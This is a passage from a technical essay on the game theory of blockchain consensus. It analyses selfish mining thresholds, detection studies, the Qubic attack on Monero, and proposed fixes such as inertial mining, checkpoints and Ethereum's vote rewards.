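|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, pool | α² | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
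| Pool, others | α(1 − α) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Others, pool | α(1 − α) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Others, others | (1 − α)² | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Hiding never earns the pool more blocks, but it can raise the pool's share. If the pool finds exactly one of the last two blocks, hiding orphans a rival's block and raises the pool's share by 1/3. If it finds neither, it loses its own block and its share falls by 1/3. Hiding therefore raises the expected share when 2α > 1 − α, or α > 1/3. For a pool with 40% of the mining power, hiding raises the expected share from 0.60 to 0.64 but lowers the expected number of blocks from 1.8 to 1.44.

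In the three-stage fork with public blocks, a miner had to win two draws in a row and so needed more than half the power. A pool with a hidden block starts ahead because the others don't know about the block and build next to it. The pool then needs to find only one block in the next two draws.

### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, turned this idea into a strategy for an endless game, which they called Selfish-Mine. The pool always builds on the last block of its own private branch and hides each block it finds. Its lead is the number of blocks by which the private branch exceeds the public one. What it publishes depends on its lead when the others find a block:

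| Lead before the others' find | What the pool does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no fork | Joins the others' new block | The others gain a block |
| 1 | Publishes its hidden block | Two public branches tie at one block each |
| 2 | Publishes everything it has hidden | Its branch is longer by one, and everyone joins it |
| 3 or more | Publishes its oldest hidden block | It stays ahead, and the others' new block will become an orphan |

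The pool risks losing a block only when its lead is one. If it finds the next block after the tie, it publishes that block at once and wins two blocks. If another miner finds the next block and extends the pool's branch, the pool and the others get one block each. If that miner extends the rival branch, the pool loses its block.

The pool's chance of winning a tie depends on γ, the fraction of the other miners' power that builds on the pool's block. Those miners build on whichever block they received first, so γ reflects how quickly the pool's block spreads compared with the rival's. At γ = 0 they all receive the rival block first, and at γ = 1 they all receive the pool's block first, even though the pool publishes it only after hearing of the rival's.

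Eyal and Sirer thought that a pool could bring γ close to 1 in Bitcoin. It could add many nodes that do no mining, listen for new blocks, and pass on the pool's block instead of the rival's.

### Where the threshold comes from

Eyal and Sirer find the threshold by calculating how often the pool has a lead of each size and adding up the rewards. A shorter derivation uses the trade-off for share payoffs, in which the pool gains α by orphaning a rival's block and loses 1 − α when one of its own is orphaned.

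Each time the pool starts by hiding a block, it can expect the following:

- It loses that block with probability (1 − α)²(1 − γ), when the others find the next two blocks and put the second on their own branch.
- It orphans one rival block by winning a tie, with probability (1 − α)[α + γ(1 − α)].
- With probability α, it finds the next block and is two ahead. The lead then shrinks by 1 − 2α per find on average, so it takes 1/(1 − 2α) finds to run out. The others make a fraction 1 − α of those finds, and all of their blocks become orphans.

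The strategy pays when α times the expected orphans exceeds 1 − α times the expected loss:

α · {(1 − α)[α + γ(1 − α)] + α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)} > (1 − α)³(1 − γ)

For α below one half, this simplifies to Eyal and Sirer's condition:

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

| γ | Calculation | Mining power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | more than 33.3% |
| 1/2 | (1/2)/2 | more than 25% |
| 1 | 0/1 | any amount |

With γ = 1, the pool never loses a hidden block, so hiding is profitable at any size.

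For a pool with 40% of the mining power and γ = 0, Eyal and Sirer's formulas give about 48% of the rewards. Out of every 100 blocks found, the pool finds 40 and keeps about 34, and the others find 60 and keep about 36. The pool loses one block for every four it orphans, and it would break even if it lost two for every three it orphaned.

If rewards were settled after 100 blocks had been found and miners were paid by the number of blocks they earned, withholding would reduce the same pool's expected count from 40 blocks to 34. Withholding therefore breaks the Nash result only when miners are paid by their share of blocks.

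Eyal and Sirer show that a large pool has a better reply to rule-followers than following the rule itself, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to follow the rule. They don't show that everyone will hide blocks, or that any particular profile with a selfish pool is an equilibrium. They do predict that such a pool would grow until it has a majority and controls the chain, because above the threshold each member earns more as the pool gets larger.

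### Two games with nothing secret

A single profitable deviation shows that following the rule is not an equilibrium, but proving that it is one requires checking every possible strategy. Secret blocks make that proof hard because each miner has to guess what the others are hiding. *Blockchain Mining Games* avoids the problem by studying two games in which all miners know about every block.

In the immediate-release game, blocks are public and a miner chooses only where to build. In the strategic-release game, a miner who finds a block must announce the find but may withhold the block, and nobody else can build on it until the miner releases it.

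In both games, the position is a pair (a, b), where a is the length of the deviator's branch and b is the length of everyone else's. With immediate release, a can be at most b + 1, because the others switch as soon as the deviator's branch is longer. With strategic release, the deviator can get further ahead by hiding blocks, and when it is ahead it can release enough of them to make the others switch.

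The proofs let the payment depth d be infinite, but for the immediate-release game Kiayias and colleagues also computed the threshold for several finite depths:

| Payment depth d | Power at which forking starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 45.4% |
| 5 | 43.2% |
| 10 | 42.2% |
| 15 | 42% |
| Infinite | 41.8% |

A greater payment depth gives a trailing miner more time to catch up, but at Bitcoin's depth of 100 the mining-power threshold is already practically the same as at infinite depth. The threshold lies between proven bounds of 36.1% and 45.5%. In the proof of the upper bound, the deviating miner contests each rival block until the others' branch is three blocks long, then contests that branch's last block instead of building on it.

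Under strategic release, the rule is provably an equilibrium if no miner has more than about 30.8% of the mining power. This threshold is the smallest solution of p³ − 6p² + 5p − 1 = 0.

The key step in the proof compares publishing a single hidden block with keeping it hidden. Publishing is worth 1 − p, relative to what the miner would earn by following the rule while the chain grows by the same length. Hiding the block leads to either a lead of two or a tie. Kiayias and colleagues value the tie at no more than p/(1 − p), the chance of winning a race from a tie if the miner never gives up. This bound is too high because a long race that fails wastes the miner's later blocks. A miner who gives up as soon as the others find the next block gets only p from the tie. With p as the tie's value, the same comparison gives a threshold of exactly one third, which is Eyal and Sirer's threshold for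 γ = 0.

### Why the numbers differ

Eyal and Sirer examined one strategy, which is profitable above one third of the mining power. Other strategies might be profitable below that. As *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (2020) points out, a threshold found this way is only an upper bound on the power a miner needs. The 30.8% bound covers all the strategies in its game, but it is too low because its proof gives the deviator more than the game does. The true threshold lies between the two, at about 32.9% according to *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, which cites calculations by Sapirshtein and colleagues.

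| Deviator loses every tie | Proved safe up to | Computed threshold | Known to be profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks released at once | 36.1% | 41.8% | from 45.5% |
| Blocks can be kept back | 30.8% | 32.9% | above 33.3% |

These figures don't apply when the deviator can win ties, because both games award every tie to the miners who follow the rule (γ = 0). In the strategic-release game, a pool with 30% of the power can't gain by deviating, but if half of the other miners build on its block in a tie, it gains from selfish mining.

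Kiayias and colleagues concede that the strategic-release game does not correspond to anything in practice, since a pool that hides a block has no reason to announce that it has one. This hardly affects their result, because they test one miner against others who follow the standard rule and would ignore an announcement anyway. Mueller-Frank and colleagues are concerned instead that the game lets each miner build only one block at each height, which reduces it to a race between two branches. In their own game, miners may build as many as they like and the others break ties at random. They call it far from obvious that the standard rule is an equilibrium there, even if every miner is small. Their alternative, inertial mining, makes miners slower to switch branches.

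Koutsoupias and colleagues keep the longest-chain rule but have each small miner leave a payment for whoever builds the next block, so a large miner earns something extra by extending a rival's branch. With a suitable payment, following the rule is the large miner's best reply at any share of mining power below 50% if miners must release blocks immediately, and up to at least 34.4% if they can choose when to release them. The drawback is that small miners give up part of their rewards to the large one.

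### The best way to hide blocks

Selfish-Mine abandons its private branch as soon as the public branch pulls ahead. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that this is often too early. In the best strategy they computed for a pool with 35% of the power and γ = 0, a pool with one block keeps mining on its own branch when the public branch has two, and gives up only when the public branch reaches three. A pool that hides its blocks can therefore gain by mining on a shorter branch, against the longest-chain rule, as in the forks where that rule was not subgame perfect.

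The best strategy earns only slightly more than Selfish-Mine. With exactly one third of the mining power and γ = 0, Selfish-Mine breaks even and the best strategy earns a 33.7% share. With 47.5% of the power, the best strategy earns 80.2% and Selfish-Mine earns 78.3%.

Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners who see a tie should pick a branch at random. This holds γ at one half however well connected the pool is, so Selfish-Mine is profitable only for pools with more than 25% of the mining power. Under the same rule, Sapirshtein and colleagues found other strategies that are profitable from 23.2%. Random choice gives a trailing pool more chances to recover, because miners may join its branch when it draws level, whereas miners who stay with the first branch they saw would ignore it.

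When they added delays to the network, the threshold fell to zero. Accidental forks now occur even if everyone follows the rule, so some positions that used to be off the path are on it. Suppose that a fork leaves a pool with k − 1 blocks against k. It can join the longer branch, or try to find two blocks in a row and give up if the others find one first. If q is the probability that it succeeds and ρ is its usual share, trying is better when

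(k + 1)q > ρ

For any pool, however small, there is a k large enough that the rule is not even a Nash equilibrium, because the pool doesn't have to start the fork itself.

Small pools would gain almost nothing from this. If the delay is short, q is about α² and ρ is about α, so a pool with 10% of the mining power needs about nine blocks on a branch that is one block behind. Almost all the forks Biais and colleagues collected were one block long.

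### Hiding blocks without leaving a trace

Selfish mining may be profitable in coins but not in dollars if the coin's price falls when people notice it. They can notice it because it produces orphans in clusters. When everyone follows the protocol and only delays cause forks, the chance that a given height has competing blocks doesn't depend on earlier heights. A selfish pool that has just orphaned two blocks in a row probably still has hidden ones, so another orphan is more likely than usual.

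In *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, Maryam Bahrani and Matthew Weinberg construct a strategy that removes the pattern. The pool still hides blocks, but when it is far enough ahead to orphan a rival's block safely, it decides at random whether to do so or to publish its own block early enough for the others to build on it. It chooses the odds so that each height has competing blocks with the same probability β, independently of the other heights. The record of blocks then looks exactly like that of a slightly slower network where everyone follows the rule.

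The pool gives up some of its orphans for this, so it needs a larger share of the mining power. If it loses every tie, the strategy is profitable from a 38.2% share, and perhaps from a little less, since the bound isn't exact.

Their formula for the pool's share is useful for other strategies too. If a fraction β of heights have competing blocks and the pool wins a fraction δ of those, its share is

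α − (1 − α − δ)β

so the pool gains exactly when δ is greater than 1 − α. The 40% pool in the Selfish-Mine example wins four out of every five contested heights, well above the 60% it needs, and about 42% of heights are contested.

The formula also limits what a cautious pool can earn. With no accidental forks, a 40% pool that contests one height in a thousand and wins every time raises its share from 40% to 40.04%. A larger gain requires more orphans, and a rise in orphans would look odd without a visible change in the network. Undetectability here refers only to the arrangement of the blocks. The timestamps and transactions in a hidden block may show that the pool made it before the rival block, and anyone watching the network live would have more evidence.

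### Signs of selfish mining in real chains

Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024), in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, looked only at the canonical chain because orphaned blocks often go unrecorded. A pool that releases hidden blocks in batches should have more consecutive blocks on that chain than expected by chance. They split the history of five currencies, up to the end of 2020, into periods of about 5,000 blocks and counted how often each miner found two blocks in a row. A miner with 30% of the mining power should have about 450 such pairs in a period, and more than 491 would be suspicious. They also corrected for the large number of tests.

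The strongest signs of selfish mining were in Monacoin, a small Japanese currency. About half of its miners looked abnormal in every period they were active, and more than 46% still did after the researchers grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same owner. The Monacoin project had reported a selfish mining attack on 13–15 May 2018, with losses of around $90,000, and the number of abnormal miners peaked in June and July. Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, also had many abnormal miners, especially in November 2018. There were fewer signs in Ethereum, which then used proof of work, and hardly any in Bitcoin or Litecoin.

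This evidence is suggestive at best, because Li and colleagues treat each miner's power as constant within a period and acknowledge that it may not be. A miner who supplied 60% of the power for half of a period and nothing for the rest would average 30% and find about 900 pairs without hiding any blocks. Miners whose machines work on several currencies often switch between them, and in November 2018, as Bitcoin Cash was splitting in two, rival camps moved machines in to support their side.

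Bahrani and Weinberg note that natural forks could also distort the test's results, because a miner who favours its own block in a tie will have more consecutive blocks on the chain. Li and colleagues simulated network delays and found that they would make only a few miners appear abnormal. Even so, it seems unlikely that half of Monacoin's miners were hiding blocks, since most were too small to profit from it. The reported attack in May 2018 is better evidence of hidden blocks than the test.

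A later case is easier to interpret because the miner announced what it was doing. In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work, began a campaign against the currency Monero and advertised it as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the block data, traffic from its pool, records kept by Monero users, and keys that Qubic released each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.4%. Qubic's share came close to or briefly passed one half in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

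Monero had many more orphaned blocks and longer forks during the campaign, but Qubic earned less than it would have by following the rule. At its average share of mining power, Selfish-Mine would be profitable only if more than 56% of the other miners mined on its block in a tie. But its share was higher while it was hiding blocks, so the average understates its chances of profiting.

Qubic also executed the attack poorly. At eleven heights, Lee and Kim found two Qubic blocks with the same parent, so the pool had been competing with itself. They suspect that it failed to coordinate its machines in the early days. Monero users monitored the pool's traffic, reconstructed some of the hidden blocks and passed them on to the network. Qubic responded by making its activity harder to see. It is hard for a pool with thousands of outside members to keep a block secret, because it has to tell them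 which block to build on.

Lee and Kim leave open whether Qubic was trying to earn more Monero. It sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay its miners bonuses, so the publicity may have been worth more to it than the blocks it lost.

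## Changing what miners do after a fork

Selfish mining works because miners who follow the longest-chain rule join any public branch that is one block longer than their own. Miners could respond differently to a fork without changing what happens when nobody forks. Two groups of researchers have worked out replacement rules, one to counter miners who hide blocks and the other to counter miners who want to rewrite payments.

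### Moving only for a long lead

Mueller-Frank and colleagues call their rule inertial mining. Miners publish every block as soon as they find it and, if there is only one chain, build on its last block. When there are several branches, the rule depends on a whole number I:

- If the longest branch leads the second longest by at least I blocks, miners build on the longest.
- Otherwise they stay on the branch they were working on and follow it as it grows.
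- If that branch splits at the very block they were working on, a public random draw picks the continuation, so all the miners working there pick the same one.

The draw must happen after miners publish their blocks, because a pool that knew the result in advance would publish only when it was going to win. With I = 1, the rule is close to Bitcoin's except in how it treats ties.

Only the miners' software would have to change, because the canonical chain is still the longest public one. However, if an attacker's branch were ahead by fewer than I blocks, users' software would accept it while most miners worked on another branch.

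Take a pool with 40% of the power that has just found a block. As before, a block of its own on the final chain is worth 1 − α to the pool, here 0.6, and orphaning a rival's block is worth α, here 0.4. Publishing at once earns 0.6. If the pool hides the block, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.4 the pool also finds the next block. It can then publish both safely, and the hidden block earns 0.6.
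- With probability 0.6 someone else finds the next block. The pool publishes, and the draw decides between the two. The pool wins half the time, and then it keeps its block and orphans a rival's, which together are worth 1.

Hiding is therefore worth 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.54, which is less than 0.6. Under the longest-chain rule with random tie-breaking, the pool would do better by staying hidden after finding its second block, because publishing two blocks against one would make all miners switch to its branch. Under inertial mining, a one-block lead isn't enough to make them switch, so the outcome still depends on the draw.

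For a general α, this kind of hiding is worth (1 − α)(α + ½), which is less than 1 − α when α is below one half. Theorem 1 extends the result to every deviation. If every miner has less than half of the mining power and I is large enough, inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium, and each miner's long-run share equals their mining power.

### How the proof charges for lost blocks

In the proof, one miner can deviate in any way while everyone else follows the rule. The others always work on the same block, so they act as a single player with power 1 − α.

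Two blocks that both follow the rule can never have the same height, because after each one the other rule-followers work at least one block higher. So if a rule-follower's block is missing from the longest chain, the block at that height belongs to the deviator, who either hid it or built it somewhere other than where the rest were working. Mueller-Frank and colleagues call the missing block "killed" and assign it to one of the deviator's blocks, usually the one that took its place. If that block is more than J places beyond the start of the deviator's run of such blocks, they assign the killed block to the first block of the run instead. J is a number smaller than I that appears only in the proof.

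Each of the deviator's blocks then scores 1 − α if it is on the longest chain, plus α for every block charged to it. A block that follows the rule scores at most 1 − α. The proof has to show that a block that breaks the rule can't be expected to score more, apart from a small correction for blocks found near the end of the period considered. The others can come to build on such a block in three ways:

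| How the others come to build on it | Probability | Score, leaving out charges from far up the run |
|---|---|---|
| No rival block appears before the deviator publishes | at most α | at most 1 − α |
| The public draw picks it | at most ½ of the remaining cases | at most 1 |
| Its branch gains a lead of I | at most (α/(1 − α))^(I − J − 1) | at most 1 |

The first two rows add up to at most (1 − α)(α + ½), as in the example, which is (1 − α)(½ − α) below the score for following the rule. The third row and the charges from far up the run must fit within that gap. Those charges arise only if the deviator keeps pace with everyone else for more than J blocks, and the chance of that falls exponentially as J grows. So the proof picks a large J, then an even larger I.

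This limits the average score, but a miner's payoff is the long-run share. The proof connects the two using the fact that no finite stretch of the past affects that share. If some strategy gave an expected share above α, the miner could follow it, restart whenever the prospects looked poor, and so end up above α with certainty. The limit on the average score rules that out.

### The size of I and the cost of waiting

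Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate how large I must be. They conjecture that a practical number is enough unless some miner is extremely close to half of the power. Their proof gives a rough idea, because its last inequality can be solved for particular miners:

| Power of the largest miner | Smallest I for which the proof works |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8 |
| 30% | 34 |
| 40% | more than 200 |

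The proof's estimates favor the deviator at every step, so a much smaller I may be enough. But the theorem alone doesn't yet give Bitcoin a usable setting, since its largest pools have had 20% to 30% of the mining power or more.

A large I would prolong accidental forks. Suppose that a delay leaves half of the mining power on each of two tied branches. Under the longest-chain rule, the next block usually resolves the fork. Under inertial mining, each half stays on its branch until one branch leads by I blocks. Each new block is equally likely to extend either branch, so this takes I² blocks on average. With I = 8 that is 64 blocks, or almost eleven hours, and with I = 34 it is about eight days.

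Mueller-Frank and colleagues' game has no delays or network outages, so this cannot happen there. They recognise the problem and suggest settling forks of one block by a random draw, without waiting for a lead. They believe that their proof covers this variant and that the results would hold despite outages, but prove neither.

### Equilibria in which one miner gets everything

No rule of this kind can work if one miner has more than half of the mining power, because such a miner gets practically the whole chain in every equilibrium (Proposition 2). The theorem and the proposition leave open only the case where a miner has exactly half.

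Proposition 1 is more surprising because it doesn't require a majority. It is an equilibrium for every miner to work only on their own chain whenever one miner is larger than each of the others. Suppose the largest miner has 15% of the power and nobody else has more than 14%. The largest miner's chain eventually becomes the longest and stays the longest. The other miners earn nothing, but none of them can gain by deviating, because nobody would ever build on their blocks.

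Mueller-Frank and colleagues call it unrealistic, since the losers would have no reason to keep mining and the value of Bitcoin would probably collapse. Their objection is convincing, but it comes from outside the model. Within the model, inertial mining is one of several equilibria, and miners have to expect one another to choose it, as in the coordination game of Biais and colleagues.

### Would miners keep to the rule after a fork?

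Theorem 1 compares payoffs from the start of the game. It shows that nobody gains by causing a fork, but not that miners would follow the rule after a fork. The usual shortcut for proving subgame perfection, checking one deviation at a time, fails for long-run shares.

Hidden blocks make subgame perfection difficult even to define. A subgame starts only at a point that all players know they have reached, and a miner who sees two blocks appear at once can't tell whether more are hidden. Proving a stronger theorem would require an equilibrium concept that specifies what miners believe about hidden blocks, and testing the rule against those beliefs after every possible history.

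It would then have to show two things. The first is that miners who start on different branches, and who follow the rule from then on, end up on the same branch. This is likely, since some miner will sooner or later find enough blocks in a row to give one branch a lead of I. But it must also be true if a deviator keeps helping whichever branch is behind, or keeps splitting the leading one near its tip. The second is that a miner who already has a stock of hidden blocks can't use it to get a long-run share above α. The argument about starting from scratch suggests that no finite stock would be enough.

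I suspect both claims are true, but they would provide little reassurance. The longest-chain rule fails in the finite game because miners have blocks to save. If a miner's payoff is its long-run share, no finite number of blocks affects it. The miner then has no reason to try to make a particular branch win, so almost any response to a fork is a best response, provided the fork ends.

In the finite game with block counts, inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium, like every plan that produces a single chain, but it is not subgame perfect. For example, in the fork with three equal miners and one stage left, J found block A and another miner put block B beside it. That miner was working on the parent of both blocks, so inertial mining has them choose between A and B at random. Their expected payoff is 2/3 of a block on B and 1/3 on A, so choosing at random gives them 1/2, and they would do better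 to stay on B.

If payoffs are shares and the last stage is known, inertial mining need not even be a Nash equilibrium. In a three-stage game, a pool with more than a third of the power gains by hiding the first block until the end, just as it does against the longest-chain rule. Rewards are settled on the longest branch when the game ends, so the other miners cannot refuse it, and the value of I makes no difference. In the theorem, the advantage from such last-minute blocks is bounded and disappears when averaged over an infinite chain.

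### Miners who care what the ledger records

In the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, a block contains payments as well as a reward, and miners care about both. One miner adds a block at each stage, and everyone sees it. Receiving a payment raises a miner's balance on every branch that contains the payment, and sending one lowers it. The coins on a branch have their full value for a miner if all the other miners' power is working on that branch, and no value if none of their power is. Goods bought with coins arrive one block after the payment, at a price that compensates for the delay.

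Miners discount each later stage by a factor δ slightly below 1, so the one-shot deviation principle holds. The solution concept is perfect public equilibrium, which is subgame perfection for strategies that depend only on the public record. Proposition 1 in this paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the longest-chain rule to be such an equilibrium. Only deviations to a position one block behind the tip need checking, because a block placed any lower would be abandoned at once.

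The condition can fail in three ways. Suppose a main branch of two blocks and a rival branch of one grow from the same parent.

Suppose a miner with power p found the rival block and others found the two main blocks. Adding a block to the main branch earns one reward R. Adding it to the rival branch produces a tie, and with probability p the miner also finds the next block and collects two rewards. Redirecting the chain to the rival branch is therefore more profitable if p is above 1/(2δ), or just over one half for a patient miner. In the finite game, the condition for a branch one block behind, α(m + 1) > 1, also gives a threshold of one half when m is 1.

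**Removing a payment.** A miner found all three blocks, and the main branch contains a payment of size Y for which the goods have already arrived. Extending the rival branch pays if pδY is greater than R. If there is no fork yet and the miner has to create one, Proposition 2 gives the condition

p²δ²Y > (1 + pδ)R

With δ close to 1, a miner with 30% of the mining power would do this for a payment of about 14½ rewards, and a miner with 10% would do it for 110 rewards. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that the attack can be profitable with smaller payments if other miners also stand to gain from the fork.

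A miner may want to postpone a payment they are making in their next block. Their balance falls as soon as others work on the block, and the goods come later. If they put the block on a fork where nobody else is working, they delay the loss, and they still get the goods if they find the next block too. A miner with half of the mining power and a discount factor of δ = 0.99 per block would do this only for payments of more than 101 rewards, about 316 bitcoins at the current reward. But a discount of 1% every ten minutes is extreme. With real interest at 2% a year, the minimum payment would be over two million rewards, so this motive hardly matters in practice.

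### Checkpoints

The replacement rule gives miners a checkpoint, a block they will not go behind. At each stage they find the longest branch that contains the previous checkpoint, and a random draw breaks any tie. The parent of that branch's last block becomes the new checkpoint. Miners then build on the longest branch beyond the checkpoint, and if several are equally long, each miner takes the one worth most to them. Sellers ship the goods once the checkpoint has reached the block with the payment.

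An example in the April 2025 version of the paper by Ebrahimi and colleagues shows how the checkpoint moves. It starts from a single chain that ends in block P:

| Block found | Its parent | Checkpoint afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | P | P |
| F1 | P | P |
| M2 | M1 | M1 |
| N1 | M2 | M2 |
| M3 | M2 | M2 |
| F2 | F1 | M2 |
| M4 | M3 | M3 |

Block F2 extends a branch that split from the chain before the checkpoint. Miners would ignore that branch even if it grew to a hundred blocks.

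Proposition 3 shows that building behind the checkpoint never pays. Nobody else will work on such a block, so its reward is worth nothing, and any payment it replaces stays on the branch that the others recognise. Proposition 4 concludes that the checkpoint rule is a perfect public equilibrium as long as no miner sends a payment in a new block larger than

R(1 − δp) / (p(1 − δ))

This is the limit on how long a payment can be postponed, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 1. There is no limit on a miner's share of mining power, so the rule holds even if one miner has 90%.

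Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that no rule can restrain a majority miner. The two results are compatible because they assume different payoffs. In Mueller-Frank and colleagues' model, a miner's long-run share depends on which branch is longest, no matter who mines on it, so a majority miner can win alone. In the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, a branch that only one miner supports is worthless at any length. Which assumption is better depends on who buys the coins. If buyers use ordinary software that accepts the longest chain, a majority miner could sell coins from a branch that the other miners refuse to mine on. Checkpoints would not stop this attack unless the buyers adopted them too.

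### How far back the checkpoint should be

A checkpoint at the newest block would rule out forks, but only if the network never failed. Ebrahimi and colleagues suppose that a fault unexpectedly splits the miners into two groups for one stage, and that each group adds a block. If checkpoints are on the newest block, each group commits to its own block and the two never agree again. The split is also not an equilibrium, because coins are worth more on the branch with more mining power, so miners on the weaker side would want to defect. If the checkpoint stays one block behind, both groups still have the same checkpoint when the fault ends, and the fork can be settled.

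Longer faults require a longer lag, and the fault must have a known maximum length. A lag of two or more blocks allows forks of unequal length beyond the checkpoint, so a miner with more than half of the mining power may again gain by redirecting the chain. Payments behind the checkpoint are still safe.

To remove the remaining motive, miners could choose among the branches beyond the checkpoint by their contents instead of their length. For example, they could choose the branch that gives miners the highest total balance. But by Proposition 6, no rule of this type, which takes every block into account, leads miners to agree after every history. Suppose two branches have equal totals, miner 1 found all the blocks on one and miner 2 all the blocks on the other, and the next block contains a tiny payment to miner 3. Whichever branch gets that block will win, so miners 1 and 2 each mine on the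 branch with their own blocks.

Miners can agree on a branch if they ignore some information. Under the rule in Proposition 7, they start at the checkpoint and at every fork compare only the first block on each side, taking the side where that block gives miners the highest total balance. Later blocks can't change the comparison, so nobody can get the others to switch by extending the losing side. But miners may settle on a branch that is worse for them overall. If the first block on one side contains a payment of Y and the last block on the other side contains a payment of 2Y, they choose the side with Y.

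The proof of this equilibrium shows that replacing recent blocks is never strictly better than extending them, but a miner with no rewards in those blocks can be indifferent. A fee that can be collected again would therefore break the equilibrium here too.

The April version proposed a different remedy, which the November version omits. Miners give each branch a weight equal to the total mining power of everyone who gains from blocks found only on that branch, and build on the heaviest branch. A large miner can't add weight to a favourite branch by working on it, because their power already counts there.

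But small miners could abuse this rule. Suppose a miner with 55% of the power has one block on a fork, and miners with 25% and 20% have two blocks on the other branch. The fork is heavier, at 55 against 45. Either small miner could add a block to their own branch with a tiny payment to the large miner, which would raise that branch's weight to 100, and everyone would switch to it. The rule therefore works only if blocks contain no payments while a fork is open, and Ebrahimi and colleagues accept this short interruption as necessary to keep the ledger working.

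### The same fork under both rules

Suppose that J and K, with 30% of the power each, have found blocks M1 and M2 on the main branch, and that a third miner with 40% has found a rival block beside M1. The third miner builds only on the rival branch and never returns to the main one. The value I = 6 is an illustration, since nobody has shown that it is large enough for a miner of this size.

| | Longest-chain rule | Inertial mining, I = 6 | Checkpoint one block back |
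|---|---|---|---|
| J and K build on | M2 | M2 | M2 |
| Lead that would make them switch | 1 block | 6 blocks | none is enough |
| Chance that the third miner ever gets it | 44% | 6% | 0 |

Both repairs make J and K harder to move, and the checkpoint makes it impossible. The checkpoint also needs no estimate of the largest miner's power, and Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that miners would keep to it after a fork, which Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not show for inertial mining. But the checkpoint proof assumes that miners publish their blocks immediately. Hidden blocks are the main problem that inertial mining solves, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say that allowing them would require a different kind of equilibrium analysis.

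The ranking reverses if the fork is accidental and lasts. For example, an outage might separate the miners until each side has built two blocks. Under inertial mining, the two sides may compete for a long time, but one eventually gains the necessary lead and the other joins it. With a checkpoint one block back, each side has fixed a checkpoint on its own branch, so neither will ever accept the other's branch.

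In March 2013, the 0.8 branch of Bitcoin's blockchain had more than 24 blocks when the 0.7 branch overtook it. Miners using version 0.8 could follow the 0.7 branch as soon as it was longer, because their software accepted its blocks. If their software had set a checkpoint less than 24 blocks back, it would have rejected the 0.7 branch, and somebody would have had to persuade the miners to override the checkpoint by hand.

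## Proof of stake: proposers and voters who are paid by later blocks

Ethereum has a checkpoint built into its protocol. Its validators deposit the blockchain's currency, ether (ETH), as a stake and vote on blocks. After two large overlapping majorities have voted for a block, no fork can replace it, but forks can still orphan newer blocks.

The protocol selects one proposer for each time period and announces the choice in advance. Proposers therefore don't race each other to produce a block, but their payment still depends on what later proposers and voters do.

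### The moves in one slot

Time in Ethereum runs in slots of 12 seconds. Each slot has one proposer and a committee of voters, whom Ethereum calls attesters. According to *Deep Diving Attestations*, an analysis of voting data, a slot goes as follows:

1. At second 0 the proposer publishes a block, which names a parent and contains transactions and earlier votes that its branch lacks.
2. Committee members vote for the block they take to be the end of the canonical chain. They vote when the slot's block reaches them, or at second 4 if it hasn't.
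3. Between seconds 4 and 8, selected validators bundle the votes and pass them on.
4. The next slot's proposer puts the votes into the next block.

Validators cast about 225 million votes a day, which makes about 31,000 in each slot.

The fork-choice rule compares branches by stake-weighted votes, so a short branch can beat a longer one. As *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) describes it, the software counts only each validator's latest vote, and a vote for a block also counts for all the blocks before it on the same branch. The software starts from an old block and follows the branch with the most weight at every fork until it reaches a block with no children, which is the head of the chain.

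A new block has no votes yet, and attackers could exploit this by holding back votes and releasing them when needed to keep two branches tied. Ethereum's developers responded with the proposer boost, which treats a block that arrives within the first four seconds of its slot as if it already had votes from 40% of a committee. After the slot ends, only real votes count.

These rules may soon change. Chowdhary (2026), in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, reports that Ethereum's next upgrade will add a role to the protocol for specialist builders, who assemble blocks for proposers. By late November 2026, developers had set a date for the upgrade on a test network but not on Ethereum itself, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

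### What a vote earns

Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, in *Incentive Compatibility of Ethereum’s PoS Consensus Protocol*, express the reward for a vote in terms of an amount x that the protocol sets:

| A canonical block includes the vote | Vote for the right block | Vote for the wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| In the next slot | x | 20x/27 |
| 2 to 5 slots later | 20x/27 | 20x/27 |
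| 6 to 64 slots later | 6x/27 | 6x/27 |

In this model, the right block to vote for is the one the next proposer builds on. A voter earns the full amount only if the next block becomes canonical, includes the vote and has the block they voted for as its parent, so voters have to predict the next proposer's choice.

A vote for the wrong block still earns most of the reward if the voter and the winning chain agree about older history. If they disagree, proposers on that chain have to ignore the vote. *Part 2* of eth2book, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that paying only participants in the winning chain discourages attacks.

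Proposers earn one seventh of the reward for each vote they include, plus transaction fees. They receive no fixed payment like Bitcoin's new coins.

In the finite mining game, a block earned one unit wherever its finder put it, so nobody could gain by starting a fork. In Ethereum, a block earns more if its parent is older, because the proposer can collect fees and votes from the skipped blocks. Pavloff and colleagues took this idea from Miles Carlsten and colleagues, who studied a version of Bitcoin in which miners earn only fees and fork to capture the transactions with the highest fees.

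### Obedient and cunning players

The game of Pavloff and colleagues has *n* slots, and the players don't know *n*. Each slot has one proposer and *a* voters, and each player moves once. The proposer chooses a parent block, users then send transactions, and the voters simultaneously choose a block. After slot *n*, the canonical chain determines all the payoffs.

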